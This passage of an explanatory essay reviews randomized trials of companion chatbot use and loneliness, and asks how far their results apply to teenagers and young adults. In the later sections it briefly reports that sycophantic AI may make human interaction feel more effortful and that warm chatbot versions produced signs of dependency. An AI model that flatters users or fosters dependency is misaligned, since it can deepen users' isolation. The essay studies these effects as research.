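Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has the same problem. It followed 183 people for 21 days and found no significant overall effect of a companion chatbot on loneliness. This is good evidence against a large effect, but the study could have missed a small one.

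### Four weeks of daily conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, who asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness with an eight-question scale.

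The first version of the paper reported some small differences between these groups. For example, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. A revised version from October 2025 reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks across the whole sample, and so did time spent with other people. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it caused either change. They mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

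News reports have paid more attention to another result, that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their loneliness at the start. Although this result comes from an experiment, it has the same weakness as a survey because participants chose how long to chat. For example, a man whose girlfriend left him in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more.

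In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's personality matters over time. They recruited a census-matched sample of 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They also randomly assigned people to emotional or political topics, and gave only some of them a chatbot that could remember earlier conversations.

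The warmer versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation than the colder ones did, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. After four weeks, they made no clear difference to social health, a combined score for loneliness and social connection. The estimate was 0.04 standard deviations better, with a plausible range from 0.02 worse to 0.10 better. Memory made no difference either, which suggests that limited memory is probably not why Sam, the UBC chatbot, failed to reduce loneliness.

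People who discussed emotional topics with the AI every day ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also surveyed 1,506 people who had only one conversation with the AI. Compared with them, the daily politics group was doing a little better and the daily emotional group about the same, so the gap may reflect a benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from discussing emotions. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

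About 23 percent of participants also came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that was somewhat more common with the warm versions. In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, they became sadder about conversations ending. Kirk and colleagues describe these as signals of dependency. That seems a little strong for sadness at the end of a study, but the findings are a reason not to treat someone's wish to keep chatting as proof that the chats help.

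The trial compared one kind of chatbot with another. Its main weakness for measuring loneliness is that it had no randomly assigned group without AI.

### The French trial

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov, which makes it much larger than all the other trials combined.

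The people who talked to AI became lonelier, felt more depressed and were less satisfied with their lives than the control group. They also ate dinner alone more often and spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated their conversations with AI as pleasant. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people slightly less inclined to go out or call someone.

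The researchers' plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), set out the possible results in advance, which makes it harder to look for a convenient result afterwards. AI conversations might help people think through their problems or encourage them to dwell on them, and might support their relationships or replace them. The researchers measured loneliness with the three-question UCLA scale and a single question scored from 0 to 10.

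The paper's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size. The planned sample was large enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, so the increase in loneliness could be so small that few participants would notice it.

Another important weakness of the trial is that the AI group had to talk about their feelings, goals and worries every day, while the control group had no similar task. Thinking about one's problems daily for 28 days might make people feel worse even if they wrote in a notebook instead. The UBC researchers at least partly avoided this problem by giving their comparison group a journal. Repeating the French trial with a third group that wrote about personal matters every day would show how much of the harm comes from AI.

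How often participants ate dinner alone is harder to explain this way. Dwelling on a problem could make someone want to stay in, but people are less likely to misremember how often they ate alone than how lonely they felt. The dinner data are probably the trial's best evidence that AI conversations reduced contact with other people.

Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which followed people over a similar period and found limited evidence of changes in wellbeing. But according to its title, sycophantic AI "makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time". If so, harm could build up slowly. After a month with a chatbot that always agrees with her, a student might find her flatmates a bit more tiresome, and only later start to see less of them.

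### How short-term relief can lead to no benefit

De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt around the time of a conversation, while the UBC researchers measured how lonely students were in general after two weeks. Both results can be right because a chatbot can make people feel better around the time of a conversation without making them less lonely in general. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers ask them right after an interaction.

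An example with invented numbers shows how small the lasting effect can be. Suppose a girl's loneliness is normally 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a chat with an AI every evening lowers it to 4 for an hour. If she is awake for 16 hours a day, her daily average falls by only 2/16, or about 0.13 points. She could truthfully tell a researcher that the chatbot makes her feel much better, even though her score on a questionnaire about her usual loneliness would barely change.

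The chatbot could even leave her lonelier overall. Suppose that because of it, she skips one evening a week with a friend, which would have lowered her loneliness by 1 point for the next 24 waking hours. The seven chats reduce her loneliness by 14 "point-hours" a week (seven times 2), but she misses out on a reduction of 24 by skipping the evening. Her average loneliness over the week's 112 waking hours rises by 10/112, or about 0.09 points, even though she feels better after every chat.

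The relief may also wear off, as the novelty of the warm chatbots did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A week may be too short to see this.

Trials longer than about a month would help, but the longest study discussed here wasn't randomised. That study, reported by PsyPost, looked at a possible cycle of loneliness and chatbot use by questioning more than 2,000 adults every three months for a year. Co-author Dunigan Folk told 404 Media that chatbots were like "social junk food", a comparison that fits what the trials suggest.

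### Where the trials disagree

| Trial | Participants | What the researchers compared | Length | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users | 14 days without AI assistants or one day | Two weeks, with a survey two weeks later | 0.10 standard deviations lower without AI, then 0.16 lower |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Several groups | Warm chatbot, other chatbots, a person or other activities | 15 minutes, or 15 minutes a day for a week | Lower after chatting, about as much as with a person |
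| UBC (UBC News) | 296 first-year students | Chatbot, another student or a journal | Two weeks | About 2 percent lower with the chatbot or journal, 9 percent with a student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people | Companion chatbot or a control group | 21 days | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Text or voice, different topics | Four weeks | No significant difference between conditions |
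| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Warm or cold chatbot, emotional or political topics | Four weeks | No clear difference from warmth, in a score that includes social connection |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | Daily personal chats or life as usual | 28 days | Higher with AI |

The French researchers found that chatbots make people lonelier, while UBC News says the Canadian trial doesn't show this. The two results are compatible, because if the French effect was around 0.06 standard deviations, the Canadian trial would almost certainly not have detected it. The French result deserves more weight on whether there is a small effect.

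The studies conflict more clearly on journaling. De Freitas and colleagues found that a chatbot relieved loneliness more than writing in a journal, while the UBC researchers found no difference. Timing probably explains most of this conflict, since the UBC students were also in a better mood right after using the chatbot than after journaling. Differences in the chatbots or the journaling tasks could explain the rest.

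In the trials by Zhao and colleagues and the French researchers, people became less lonely when one team took AI away and lonelier when the other added AI conversations. Both trials also found changes in how much people saw each other. These results are the best experimental support for the idea that AI substitutes for human company. The support would be stronger if both trials had studied the same kind of use, because AI might replace small favours between people in one case and encourage brooding in the other.

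No trial contradicts the finding that chatbots provide brief relief. The disagreement is about whether that relief leads to any lasting benefit, and current evidence suggests it probably doesn't for most adults.

### How far the results apply to people aged 15 to 22

None of these trials set out to study people under 18, although many of Gallup's respondents were that young. The average participant in Fang and colleagues' trial was almost 40. The UBC students were the right age, but they had just arrived at a university full of other people looking for friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, noted that AI companions might be more valuable to people with fewer opportunities to socialise, such as isolated elderly adults. The same might be true of a 16-year-old in a village with no evening buses.

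A four-week trial of adults can't show how chatbots affect teenagers, and age could change the results in either direction. Teenagers spend the school day with other people whether or not they have a chatbot, so AI may displace less of their social contact than it does for an adult who lives alone and works from home. But teenagers are still learning how to make up after an argument or talk to someone they fancy, and practising on a chatbot that never takes offence could help them learn or put them off trying with people.

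The French researchers planned a separate analysis of people aged 18 to 24. Its results would be the most relevant to Gallup's older respondents, especially since France was one of the countries Gallup surveyed.

The trials come mainly from France, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. The last three are the countries where young people in Gallup's survey used AI least. A Brazilian teenager who lives with her grandparents and cousins may need a chatbot's company less than a student renting a room in London, or have less privacy to use one.

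A more basic problem is that the researchers told people to chat, whereas Gallup's respondents had chosen to. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier study in which 118 people had seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks and did not come to see it as a friend. Someone who has spent months with a character she picked on a companion app may benefit much more from it, but may also be more vulnerable to harm.

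The amount of use differs too. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. The Character.AI users who donated their chats exchanged about 100 messages per session. Many of Gallup's users, however, may have talked to AI for company only once or twice, which is less than any of the longer trials required. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 percent did so every week.

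The trials can still give a rough idea of how much of the link between loneliness and AI use in the Gallup survey could be due to AI. If 25 percent of young people would be lonely even without AI, and using it made them lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, as in Zhao and colleagues' first result, about 28 percent of users would be lonely. This assumes that loneliness follows a bell curve. The gap would be 3 percentage points, compared with 16 in the earlier invented example, where it arose only because lonely people were more likely to use AI.

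If Gallup's gap is large, an effect of this size would explain only a small part of it. Most of the gap would have to come from differences that already existed between young people who use AI for company and those who don't. But a few weeks of mild use may be a poor guide to the effects of several years of heavy use, and the effect could be much larger than average for a small number of young people.
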